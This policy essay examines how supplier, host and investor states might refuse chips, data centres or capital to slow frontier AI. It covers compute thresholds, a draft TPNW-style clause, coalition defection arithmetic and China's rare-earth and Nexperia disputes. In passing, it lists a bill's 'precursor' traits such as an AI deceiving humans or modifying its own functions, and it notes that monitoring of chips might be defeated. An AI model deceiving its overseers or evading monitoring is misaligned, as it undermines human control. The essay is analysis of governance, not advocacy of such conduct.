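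A state has good reasons to host a data centre, which brings construction spending, some jobs, tax revenue and nearby computing for its own companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues predict that hosts will also have a substantial say over what safety tests a model must pass, though less than the states where the developers are based. If they are right, a government worried about AI might do better to stay a host and set conditions, because it could not inspect a project it had expelled.

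At full size, the Emirati project could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Refusing to host it would free that electricity for other customers but damage the UAE's reputation as a reliable place to build.

A host's reputation for reliability may matter more than cheap power. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank paper (Lokshin 2026), models trade in computing among 85 countries. Production costs in the model differ by only 12–20%, because hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at world prices. Small differences in regulation, financing or trust cancel the advantage of cheap electricity. A host that threatened to cut off one customer would therefore frighten away others, even if it never acted on the threat. NATO allies that hinted at expelling the nuclear bombs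 they hosted did not face this commercial risk.

### Refusals so far

The best-known refusals have come from American towns and counties. On 3 November 2026 voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and sided against the industry in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which used CNBC's count. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

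People might raise the same objections to a large factory, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that fear of AI taking jobs also drives the opposition, so some of it concerns the technology itself. Still, no local or national government appears to have turned away a data centre to reduce the risk of superintelligence.

The reasons for a refusal affect what a developer can offer in return. A town worried about its electricity bills may drop its objection if the company pays for new power lines. A government worried about superintelligence would want something different, such as a limit on training. It could avoid a quarrel with Washington by citing the grid as its reason, much as Kazakhstan once suspended Russian missile tests on safety grounds. But if it never said what it wanted, the developer would have no reason to grant it.

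Full electricity grids have done more than any vote to keep data centres out of Europe. A new data centre may wait up to ten years for a grid connection in the Netherlands and up to seven in Germany, according to figures from the International Energy Agency and local reporting that Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected. Waits also reach seven years in Northern Virginia, one of the busiest data centre regions in the United States. For developers, these delays have much the same effect as a refusal, although the governments have not decided to refuse AI.

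Developers have mostly responded by going elsewhere. Some have reportedly turned from Germany to Belgium because of the German backlog. In the United States they choose states with friendly governments, often far from large cities. Others stay and generate their own electricity, which can bring a project into operation a year or more sooner. The Colossus data centre in Tennessee, for example, has about 460 MW of gas turbines on site. But turbines are getting scarce, and GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, has sold out through 2028. Grid congestion doesn't prevent developers from using turbines, but a government that meant to refuse could also forbid them.

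Little evidence so far suggests that local opposition has slowed frontier AI. The computing capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The November votes are too recent to have affected that trend, and a record set in one favourable place does not measure how many projects have failed elsewhere. Still, 41 towns and counties can refuse without causing a shortage if another county accepts the data centres.

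Wider American restrictions could change this. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills that would block new data centre development, and some members of Congress want a national moratorium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that the broadest proposals will pass. If opposition added a year to a typical American project, the United States would fall from second to fifth among the ten countries in their model, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. American voters who block data centres may therefore give foreign hosts more leverage.

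### What sovereign funds could withhold

States can also refuse to invest. Sovereign wealth funds have invested in some frontier AI companies, and they are rich enough to matter. Saudi Arabia's fund has roughly $1 trillion, about half as much as Norway's. Selling everything it owns would pay for about a year and a half of the biggest American technology companies' spending on data centres.

No fund would put all its money into AI, so its actual leverage is much smaller. Those companies were due to spend at least $670 billion in 2026, and worldwide spending on data centres was on course to reach nearly $1 trillion. If the Saudi fund had been investing $50 billion a year in AI, about 5% of its assets, and then stopped, the shortfall would at first be about 5% of the worldwide total and would shrink as other investors stepped in.

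Egan describes the May 2025 agreements with Saudi Arabia, worth over $80 billion, as cross-border investments made through several company deals. The Saudi government therefore has no $80 billion contribution to an American laboratory that it could withdraw. Humain is seeking foreign investors for data centres in Saudi Arabia.

Much of the spending comes from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which can pay for many data centres from their profits, though less easily than before. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. They would then need to draw on savings or raise more outside money, which would give investors somewhat more influence. But these companies can borrow from banks and bond buyers all over the world, and investors who sold their existing shares would have little more effect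 than Norway did when it sold its shares in weapons makers.

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic seem more exposed to investors' refusal, since they depend more on new investment. But most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. At the New Mexico site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. A fund that refused to buy shares in OpenAI would not directly remove any of those chips, although OpenAI might eventually have trouble paying to use them. Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing.

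In April 2026, prompted by the war with Iran, Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI and slow the expansion of data centres, but probably would not derail it. A deliberate withdrawal by Gulf investors would probably have a similar effect, though it might be weaker because it would not disrupt shipping or energy supplies.

An investor could get more leverage from a smaller sum by choosing when to withhold it. If a large investor pulled out a few weeks before a developer had to pay for chips, the developer could be in serious trouble, even if it could have replaced the money within a year. A fund that wanted a concession would do best to negotiate before such a payment fell due. It could not do this often, because developers would soon stop relying on it.

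If the Gulf funds withdrew their money, they might also harm other hosts before they harmed an American company. MGX, an Emirati investment fund, is backing the $30 billion French project. If it pulled out in protest against frontier AI, France would lose a site it wanted, while OpenAI and Google could keep building in Texas.

A state fund that refused to invest in AI companies would give up a form of insurance as well as expected profits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that if AI shifts income from workers to companies, states with no share of the AI industry could lose tax revenue and have nothing to replace it. Stakes in AI companies are one way to insure against that loss, and a government that sold them would be less able to support people whose jobs had disappeared. If its refusal failed to slow AI down, it would still risk losing the tax revenue.

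## Drafting an AI counterpart to the ban on assistance and hosting

Governments that wanted to jointly refuse to supply chips, sites or money would first have to agree on what they were refusing to support. The TPNW's drafters hardly had to discuss this, because everyone knows what a nuclear weapon is and nine states already have them. Nobody has built superintelligence, and experts would argue about whether a given system qualified. The chips and electricity that might be used to build it are also used to translate documents, write software and run online shops.

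A ban on helping to "develop superintelligence" might apply to very little at first. Norwegian People's Aid reads the nuclear treaty as counting help as assistance only when the forbidden activity is under way or close to starting. Forecasters disagree about how close superintelligence is, so under the same reading a supplier could argue for years that its help did not count because superintelligence was still theoretical. An AI treaty needs to forbid something that developers can already do and that outsiders can recognise.

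### Limits on training compute

One option is to limit training compute, the number of calculations, or operations, used to train a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would pause work on systems at or above 10²⁵ operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

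A compute threshold is attractive because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and inspectors can count them and check how long they run. But it is easy to pick the wrong threshold. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations. A ban at 10²⁶ would have missed all of those models, including some that advanced the frontier. The American bill's threshold of 10²⁵ might have caught more of them, but his statement doesn't show how many exceeded it.

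Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high. Without inspection, a compute limit is therefore much less objective than it looks, because a refusing state that relied on such estimates could cut off a developer that had obeyed the limit.

Even a well-chosen limit goes out of date, because training keeps getting more efficient. If a dangerous model needs *D* operations today, the legal limit is *L*, and efficiency improves by a factor *a* each year, then

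years until a dangerous model fits under the limit = ln(*D*/*L*) / ln *a*.

Suppose *D* is 10²⁶ and *L* is 10²⁴. Barnett cites estimates of yearly improvement that range from threefold to sixtyfold. The limit would last just over four years at the lowest rate and less than fourteen months at the highest. To keep it equally strict, the parties would have to cut it every year to a third of its previous level at the lowest rate, or to a sixtieth at the highest.

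Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows *D*, so they set their limit low, below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Under the agreement, developers could keep running existing models of that size but could not train new ones.

A training limit also doesn't cover what happens after training. Developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, and Barnett warns that governments may need to monitor this too if it produces dangerous abilities.

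### Definitions by capability

A definition based on what a system can do comes closer to what people fear. The American bill, according to Stan, covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower bar, covering AI that can "match or exceed" humans across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could try to apply that definition to some models already on sale.

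Small differences in wording matter this much because there is no good measure of AI ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. Benchmark scores measure something related to ability, but equal rises in score need not mean equal improvements.

Narrower capabilities are easier to test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help, so that testers can compare their success. Some developers specify in advance which of these capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, and a treaty could do the same.

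Timing is a bigger difficulty for a ban on assistance. Capability tests require a trained model, and by the time one exists, the chips have arrived and the investors have paid. Stopping further help would not undo the training, and Barnett thinks it could be infeasible to prove to other states that a developer had deleted every copy of the model. When memory leaves the factory, its maker cannot know what a model will be able to do a year later. Capability tests are useful for deciding whether a company may release a model, but they come too late to guide its suppliers.

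### Definitions by activity

The TPNW forbids acts such as developing, testing and possessing. The closest equivalent for AI would be to forbid a way of developing it. The leading candidate is AI-led AI research, usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors. Casar has proposed a "skinny bill" against it. Barnett explains that it is a sensible target because a model that could automate AI research might make rapid progress merely by running, which would make rules aimed at human researchers far less effective.

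The larger Sanders–Casar bill would address the same danger by banning any system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six of these "precursor" traits, beginning with "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

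*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the American libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement and would outlaw systems that frontier laboratories already have. The second objection is strong, since the sponsors' own press release said current models could "automate research to build smarter AI". The article also cites METR, a nonprofit evaluator, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research.

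The drafting is poor even if supporters do want to outlaw those systems, because a ban on a *capacity* covers any model that could automate research, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A ban on the activity would leave such a model available for other work. A developer also knows whether it has put AI systems in charge of its experiments, but it may not know everything a model can do.

Outsiders would have trouble telling this activity apart from other computing. Scher and colleagues would enforce the research restrictions they propose partly through interviews and whistleblowers. That could work while few people can advance the frontier, but less well once AI systems are doing the research and there are fewer people to interview.

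A treaty would probably have to combine a compute limit with a ban on AI-led research. Inspectors can check the compute limit with reasonable confidence, and the ban covers the most dangerous way to get around that limit.

### What existing proposals ask of suppliers, hosts and investors

The MIRI agreement would start with the United States and China as the first members of its Executive Council. Their coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unregulated. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep computing power equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

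These numbers are fairly consistent with each other. An H100 running at half its rated speed in the low-precision arithmetic now common in AI performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them would need a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A cheat would have to link many such clusters. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI agreement, lists better methods for linking clusters among the main threats to such limits.

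The agreement covers suppliers through export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them. Scher and colleagues at MIRI also expect that the council may admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", a description that would fit the Netherlands or South Korea. Still, the two governments with the biggest AI projects would run the agreement, whereas the nuclear ban came from states with no bomb. Scher and colleagues chose this design because they estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

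Middle powers could form a coalition without the United States and China. One plan for such a coalition would control members' exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. If a state kept trying to build superintelligence, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The plan is closer to the TPNW in who would start it, but the TPNW contains no sanctions against states that stay out. The plan suggests borrowing inspection rules like those in the MIRI agreement.

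The Sanders–Casar bill would bind people under American jurisdiction. As Reason describes it, the bill would bar them from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a forbidden system. The ban on funding plainly covers investors, and the ban on possession might cover a data centre owner with the system on its machines. A foreign memory-chip maker does none of these four things. The bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations, which is stricter than the knowledge test in nuclear law. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. When they introduced the bill, it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

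An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop construction of new American data centres until Congress legislated against the dangers of AI.

| Proposal | Suppliers | Hosts | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs | Large clusters only at monitored sites | Mainly through sanctions on states that refuse to join |
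| Middle-power coalition | Export controls on AI hardware and software | Monitoring borrowed from the MIRI agreement | Mainly through sanctions |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Export controls as an aim of foreign policy | Perhaps, through the ban on possession | Ban on funding |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Chip exports only to countries with suitable AI laws | No new American data centres for now | Indirectly |

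### A model clause

A general ban on assistance would also cover kinds of help that nobody had thought to list. Adapted from the TPNW, it might run like this:

> 1. No party may help, encourage or induce anyone to carry out a prohibited AI activity, or allow one on its territory.
> 2. The prohibited activities are (a) training a model with more operations than the annex permits, and (b) letting AI systems choose and run experiments aimed at building more capable general-purpose AI unless a person approves each experiment.
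> 3. Help includes supplying chips, components, equipment, electricity, premises or new capital, if the party knows this would contribute significantly to a prohibited activity.
> 4. Parties shall presume such knowledge if the recipient has announced that it intends to build superintelligence, or refuses inspection. A party may rebut the presumption with inspection results.
> 5. Parties shall apply these rules to companies and persons under their jurisdiction, and shall review the annex every six months.

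The third paragraph contains two tests from nuclear law, one for significant contribution and one for knowledge. It uses "would contribute" instead of the ICRC's looser "capable of contributing". The fourth paragraph builds on the ICRC's view that the facts can sometimes prove knowledge. Many AI laboratories have supplied such facts themselves. Scher and colleagues note that these laboratories openly aim to surpass humans at all cognitive tasks.

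Paragraph 2(b) is the weakest part. If it required approval for each experiment, a laboratory that runs thousands a day could hire people to approve them without reviewing them. If it required approval only for each research programme, AI systems could do nearly everything else unsupervised. Negotiators would have to settle on something in between, and developers would look for loopholes in it.

### The memory maker

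Suppose a South Korean company makes half the world's high-bandwidth memory, and projects that break the compute limit use a tenth of all AI chips. The company then probably supplies about half of those projects' memory, even though nine-tenths of its sales go to lawful work. Its supply is a significant contribution because the test is how much the help matters to the forbidden activity, not how much of the supplier's business it represents.

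The case fails on the knowledge test. When a shipment of memory chips leaves the factory, nobody in South Korea can tell whether it will be used in a forbidden training run, but the government does know that, statistically, some of the country's chips will be. If this general knowledge is enough, the government has to stop every sale, whereas a test that requires knowledge about a particular shipment lets all sales continue. The choice between these readings hardly matters for enriched uranium, which has few uses, but it determines whether the memory industry can stay in business.

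The presumption in paragraph 4 does not settle this alone, because the company's direct customer may be a chip designer that has announced nothing about superintelligence. South Korea would need reports from further down the supply chain. It could require buyers to record which memory goes into which AI chip and which data centre receives the chip, and stop supplying designers whose chips are repeatedly found at uninspected sites. These records would miss smuggled chips and those already sold, so some memory would still reach forbidden projects without anyone in South Korea knowing.

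### The host of a one-gigawatt campus

The second state leases land and sells electricity to a foreign developer that runs a one-gigawatt campus. Going by OpenAI's Abilene site, the campus could hold around 500,000 chips. Even if each ran only as fast as an H100 at half speed, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over half an hour and 10²⁶ in less than two and a half days. Real training runs are less tidy than this calculation, but annual inspections would be useless because a run could start and finish between visits.

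If a forbidden run takes place on the campus, the host has contributed significantly to it. The host's contribution is less clear if the developer trains its models in Texas and uses the campus to serve customers and run experiments. AI-led research may consist largely of running existing models, so forbidden work could still happen at a site that does no large-scale training.

The host can see the power lines and the delivery lorries but not the calculations, and a government that earns money from the site has a reason not to ask about them. Under a knowledge test alone, it could avoid the risk of having to close the campus by not investigating and then pleading ignorance. The presumption removes this advantage if the developer has announced its aim or keeps inspectors out. The host would then have to produce evidence to rebut the presumption or cut off the power.

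Tax breaks might breach the clause on a separate ground, inducement. The ICRC reads inducement in the nuclear treaty as making a forbidden activity significantly more attractive to whoever carries it out. A general tax holiday for data centres would hardly qualify, but a special one for a site built to train forbidden models might.

To rebut the presumption, the host would need continuous monitoring that distinguishes training from ordinary use. Scher and colleagues propose starting with inspectors who have ongoing physical access to the chips, and later building tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips. Barnett warns that developers might defeat such monitoring, or that rival governments might not trust it. As a last resort, inspectors could confirm that the chips were off, but shutting them down would also end the lawful work at the site.

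### The fund with a minority stake

In the last case, a sovereign fund that owns 3% of a frontier developer puts $1 billion into a new share issue worth $20 billion. This time knowledge is easy to prove, because the developer has told its investors what it hopes to build. It is much harder to say whether the fund contributes significantly.

The fund's existing 3% stake probably doesn't breach the clause, which covers only new capital. Its new $1 billion is 5% of the money raised, which a court might or might not call significant. The developer could probably have raised that money elsewhere, but this is no defence under the test. If twenty funds each provide 5%, they finance the entire share issue, yet each can argue that its own part was small. Because the test applies to each helper separately, it is better suited to a supplier with a large market share than to many small investors.

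A fixed sum would work better. Paragraph 3 could treat any new investment above, say, $100 million as significant and require funds to report what they buy. The parties would also have to add together smaller investments by the same owner, or a fund could invest $99 million several times. Inspecting how the developer spent the money would achieve little, as with earmarking a loan to a missile maker, because the investment would free up the developer's other money. The American bill bans funding outright, which avoids most of these arguments.

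### Supplying on conditions

Under paragraph 4, a party may keep supplying a developer that aims at superintelligence as long as inspections find nothing forbidden. If negotiators deleted the paragraph's last sentence, the party would have to refuse such a developer altogether. Negotiators would have to choose between the two versions early, because they need different institutions.

Trade in nuclear material is already largely conditional. The ICRC points out that export-control regimes prohibit some transfers, attach conditions to others, and let a state withhold material that it believes will go into weapons. AI chips are more like uranium than warheads because most of their uses are lawful, which is a good reason to copy the rules for uranium. Sanders's moratorium bill would similarly make American chip exports depend on the buyer's laws. The Netherlands or South Korea could in turn make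 their supplies to American projects depend on inspection.

Conditions also give the developer terms it can agree to. Admitting inspectors is unpleasant, and Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, but a company that refused might lose far more. The supplier keeps its income, learns what the project is doing, and can still stop deliveries later.

The case for outright refusal is that it doesn't depend on detecting violations. Monitoring technology is immature, and a one-gigawatt campus might finish a forbidden training run before inspectors could agree on what it was. Cutting off the power afterwards would not get rid of the model. Conditions on hosting would therefore have to prevent forbidden runs, with the host approving large runs before they start and the chips technically unable to exceed what it has approved. A government that taxes a campus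 also has a conflict of interest, because accepting that the campus must close would mean losing that revenue.

Hosts can best set conditions, since they can put inspectors in the building and control the electricity. A memory-chip maker's government can't inspect a data centre in Texas without American permission, so it would have to rely on a shared inspectorate or on the host's reports. Investors are in a weaker position still, because they have little leverage over the developer once they have paid, though they could pay in instalments and stop if an inspection failed. If a developer won't admit inspectors at all, outright refusal is the only one of the two policies left.

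## Keeping a refusal in force against substitution, defection and retaliation

Refusing gives a government leverage only for as long as it keeps refusing, whether it refuses outright or only until a developer admits inspectors. The developer may find another supplier, a member of the coalition may start selling again, or the target may punish the refusing states until they give up. These dangers reinforce each other, because punishment gives members a reason to defect, and a member that defects becomes a substitute supplier.

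### Four suppliers and the temptation to sell

Take another invented case, in which four states each supply 25% of an input that a project needs. Any state that keeps selling can raise its deliveries by 10 percentage points within a year. If *k* states refuse, they withdraw 25*k* points and the others can add up to 10 × (4 − *k*), so after a year

unmet share (in %) = max(0, 35*k* − 40).

If one state refuses alone, the project still gets all it needs, because the other three can add 30 percentage points to replace the 25 withdrawn. If two refuse, the project lacks 30% of what it needs.

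The table below assumes that each percentage point of sales earns $100 million a year in profit at the normal price, $200 million when 30% of the need is unmet and $300 million when 65% is. The third column shows what a member would earn by resuming sales while the others still refused. These profit figures and the chances of a concession are invented.

| States refusing | Unmet share | Yearly profit for a member that resumes sales | Chance of a concession | Value of the concession at which each member stays |
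|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | $2.5 billion | 0% | No value is enough |
| 2 | 30% | $3.3 billion | 15% | Above $56 billion |
| 3 | 65% | $7 billion | 30% | Above $80 billion |
| 4 | 100% | $10.5 billion | 50% | Above $77.5 billion |

When all four refuse, a member that leaves can sell 35 points at $300 million each and earn more than four times what it did before the dispute. Members can gain more by leaving as the coalition puts more pressure on the project.

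A member prefers to stay if

(*p* − *q*) × *V* + *C* + *F* > *G* + *R*.

Here *p* is the chance of a concession if the member stays, *q* is the chance if it leaves, and *V* is what the concession is worth to it. *C* is any compensation it gets for staying, and *F* is any penalty for leaving. *G* is the profit from resuming sales, and *R* is the cost of the retaliation it would escape by leaving. The last column of the table assumes that *R* is $5 billion and that *C* and *F* are zero.

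Only the difference between *p* and *q* counts, because a member that leaves still benefits if the others win. A limit on superintelligence would protect a defector as well as anyone else. Suppose each state valued such a limit at $60 billion. A coalition of two states would hold, but a coalition of four would not, because staying would be worth $12 billion to each of the four members and leaving would be worth $15.5 billion. A $4 billion penalty for leaving would keep all four in. Penalties are cheaper than compensation, because a penalty that works never has to be imposed, while the coalition would have to pay compensation every year.

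The defector's high profit lasts only while the others go on refusing. If they all resume sales, each earns $2.5 billion again. A member that expects the coalition to break up therefore wants to be the first to leave, so even a false rumour of defection could cause a member to defect.

The main AI suppliers are better placed to sustain a refusal than these four states because they sell different things. A project needs both Taiwanese processors and South Korean memory. If both governments refused and South Korea then gave in, AI companies would still be short of processors and could do little with more memory except stockpile it. South Korea would therefore gain less by leaving the coalition, and its departure would do less harm. But a second country's refusal would also add little to the shortage, so it would mainly serve to spread the retaliation across two countries.

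### China's rare-earth controls

China recently used this kind of refusal against the United States, over rare earths, and gained something by it. Rare earths are 17 metals used mainly in strong permanent magnets for cars, wind turbines, weapons and data centres. In 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% and made 94% of the magnets, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA).

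On 4 April 2025, just after President Trump announced tariffs on individual countries, China began requiring export licences for seven heavy rare earths and for magnets containing them. Its magnet exports fell to 1,239 tonnes in May, 74.3% less than a year earlier, according to S&P Global. Carmakers in the United States and Europe ran short in April and May, and some temporarily closed factories. China then granted licences, and by December exports had recovered to 5,952 tonnes. But importers kept paying more, and European prices for rare earths reached up to six times those in China, according to an IEA commentary.

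On 9 October China announced much broader controls. They added five elements and required licences for foreign-made parts that contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese technology, much as the American foreign direct product rule does. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk.

Three weeks later the two governments made a deal. *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), published by the White House, lists the terms. China suspended the October controls for a year and promised to buy American soybeans and stop shipments of certain chemicals used to make fentanyl. The United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and suspended its measures against Chinese shipping for a year. It also suspended the Affiliates Rule, under which companies at least half owned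 by a blacklisted firm face the same restrictions as their owner. *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the rule's suspension as an exchange for the delay of China's October controls.

China won this concession largely by threatening controls it had not fully applied, and the spring shortage had made the threat believable. But the Affiliates Rule was only a few weeks old, so the United States gave up little it had come to rely on. China also made substantial promises in the deal.

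China has kept the threat of new rare earth controls in place. On 9 November 2026 it extended their suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Exporters still need a licence for each shipment of the seven elements restricted in April 2025, according to the news blog Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), although the White House had described the 2025 deal as the "de facto removal" of controls dating back to 2023. China has also suspended, until 27 January, a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but it still bars sales to the American military, according to the state-run Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

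Substitution for Chinese rare earths has been slow. The IEA expects that by 2035 about half of rare earth demand outside China will be met by existing mines there, even with planned expansions. Existing refineries would meet a quarter and magnet factories less than a fifth. Closing the gap would require investing about $60 billion over ten years. Government financing commitments for new critical mineral projects more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, to $65 billion, according to Hiru News' *China's rare earth curbs put trillions at risk says IEA*.

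Buyers also have quicker defences. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan worked with its industry to cut demand to 30% below the 2010 level. The IEA estimates that a one-year stockpile for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of about $200 million. A buyer with a year's supply could wait out a refusal as short as the one in 2025. AI companies would find it harder to stockpile chips because they are already short of them.

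### Nexperia and the Dutch government's retreat

The Netherlands, a smaller state, fared less well in its dispute over Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech that makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, took emergency powers over Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, which no government had invoked since 1952. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he was concerned that Nexperia's chief executive had improperly transferred assets, money and technology abroad. An Amsterdam court separately suspended the chief executive and put Wingtech's shares under independent management.

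China responded with an export control that applied only to Nexperia's Chinese sites. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from its plant in Dongguan, according to the head of the Chinese unit, quoted in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

Carmakers felt the effects within a month because the missing chips, though cheap, are needed to finish a car. On 16 October the European carmakers' association warned that production could stop, and industry groups forecast severe effects within two to four weeks (Caixin Global, *China Netherlands tussle over Nexperia threatens global auto supply chain*, 2025). Volkswagen told its workers to expect possible stoppages, DW reported. Honda suspended production in Mexico on 28 October (De Alba, *Honda Halts Mexico Production After Losing Nexperia Chip Supply*, 2025). The next day the European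 association said plants might have to stop within days (Transport Topics, 2025).

The same US–China trade deal restored supplies, with China promising to let Nexperia's exports resume. The Netherlands had held its own talks with China, but Karremans said the two powers had "informed" it of their deal (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025*, 2025). On 19 November, 50 days after issuing the order, he suspended it and called this a constructive step.

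China did not get the company back, because the minister had no power over the court. In November 2026 the court imposed further restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million for breaking them, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. The part of the Dutch action that the minister could withdraw lasted seven weeks, but the court's part has lasted more than a year. A government that expects pressure might therefore do better to write its refusal into law and leave enforcement to the courts, though it would then have less to offer if the target wanted to negotiate.

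Nexperia has in effect split into two companies. The Dutch side cannot use the Chinese plants that package and test chips, and the Chinese side cannot get wafers from the factories in Germany and Britain. Nexperia China says it rebuilt a domestic supply of wafers in 330 days, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). Such a precise replacement time is rare, but the figure comes from the company and marks the start of production more than full replacement. Yicai Global described output in July and August as trial production, and Nexperia China expected to complete domestic supply chains for its three main product lines only by the end of 2026, about fifteen months after the dispute began.

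The Dutch side booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025 (Evertiq, 2026, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*). Its revenue is growing again but reached only $389 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Evertiq, 2026, *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units*), about 24% below its quarterly average for 2025. It is also suing Wingtech and three others for $2 billion, alleging that they set up a competing supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Each side's refusal thus pushed the other to develop its own replacements for what it used to buy.

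Nexperia's chips are among the easiest to copy, so fifteen months is a poor guide to how long replacing a lithography machine would take. It does suggest that a refusal to supply ordinary components has to produce a concession within about a year.

### Why China's success may not carry over

China's success depends on more than its market share. South Korea makes 83% of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips and the Netherlands makes all the EUV machines, shares comparable to China's 91% of refining. China is in a stronger position mainly because it can withstand more retaliation. It does not rely on the United States for its defence, and it can offer or deny access to a huge market. It is also a single government, equivalent to all four suppliers in the invented case combined, so it has no coalition partner that might defect.

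China also asked for fairly little. Suspending a new export rule is a much smaller concession than slowing down the country's leading AI companies. The suppliers would have a better chance with a modest demand, such as inspections at the largest data centres, than with a demand to stop.

The Democratic Republic of Congo has restricted exports of cobalt, Zimbabwe of lithium and Mozambique of graphite, according to Enlit World, an energy trade publication. These controls show that smaller states can refuse to export, but not that their refusal can get a great power to change its policy.

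Many states with some leverage seem to prefer not to use it openly. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, found that South Korea, Singapore and India handle AI policy between the United States and China by delaying commitments, aligning with each power selectively and acting as go-betweens. An outright refusal would end that flexibility.

### How the United States or China could punish suppliers

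The United States could retaliate most quickly by cutting off AI models, as in its June 2026 order to Anthropic. Such an order would immediately affect a country whose hospitals and ministries ran on American models. Losing access to new American AI chips would affect the country more slowly, since it could keep using the chips it had.

Tariffs take months to work. Brookings points to Section 232, an American law on trade and national security, whose existing framework covers semiconductors and the machines that make them. American chipmakers and data centres would pay part of any tariff on Dutch lithography machines or Korean memory, so Washington might prefer to tax cars or another product it could do without.

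The most serious threat is to withdraw military protection, as the United States did with New Zealand. Even without a formal decision, an ally would in effect lose that protection if an adversary began to doubt that the United States would defend it.

China can retaliate mainly through minerals and factories. The IEA reports that in January 2026 China tightened controls on exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses, which shows that it can single out one American ally. It could also do to any European or Asian company with plants in China what it did to Nexperia.

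A coalition worried about superintelligence would have reason to refuse both the United States and China, since slowing only one would help the other. But this would expose it to punishment from both. The Netherlands has American support when it restricts lithography exports to China, but it would have nobody's support if it restricted exports to the United States too.

### Sharing the cost

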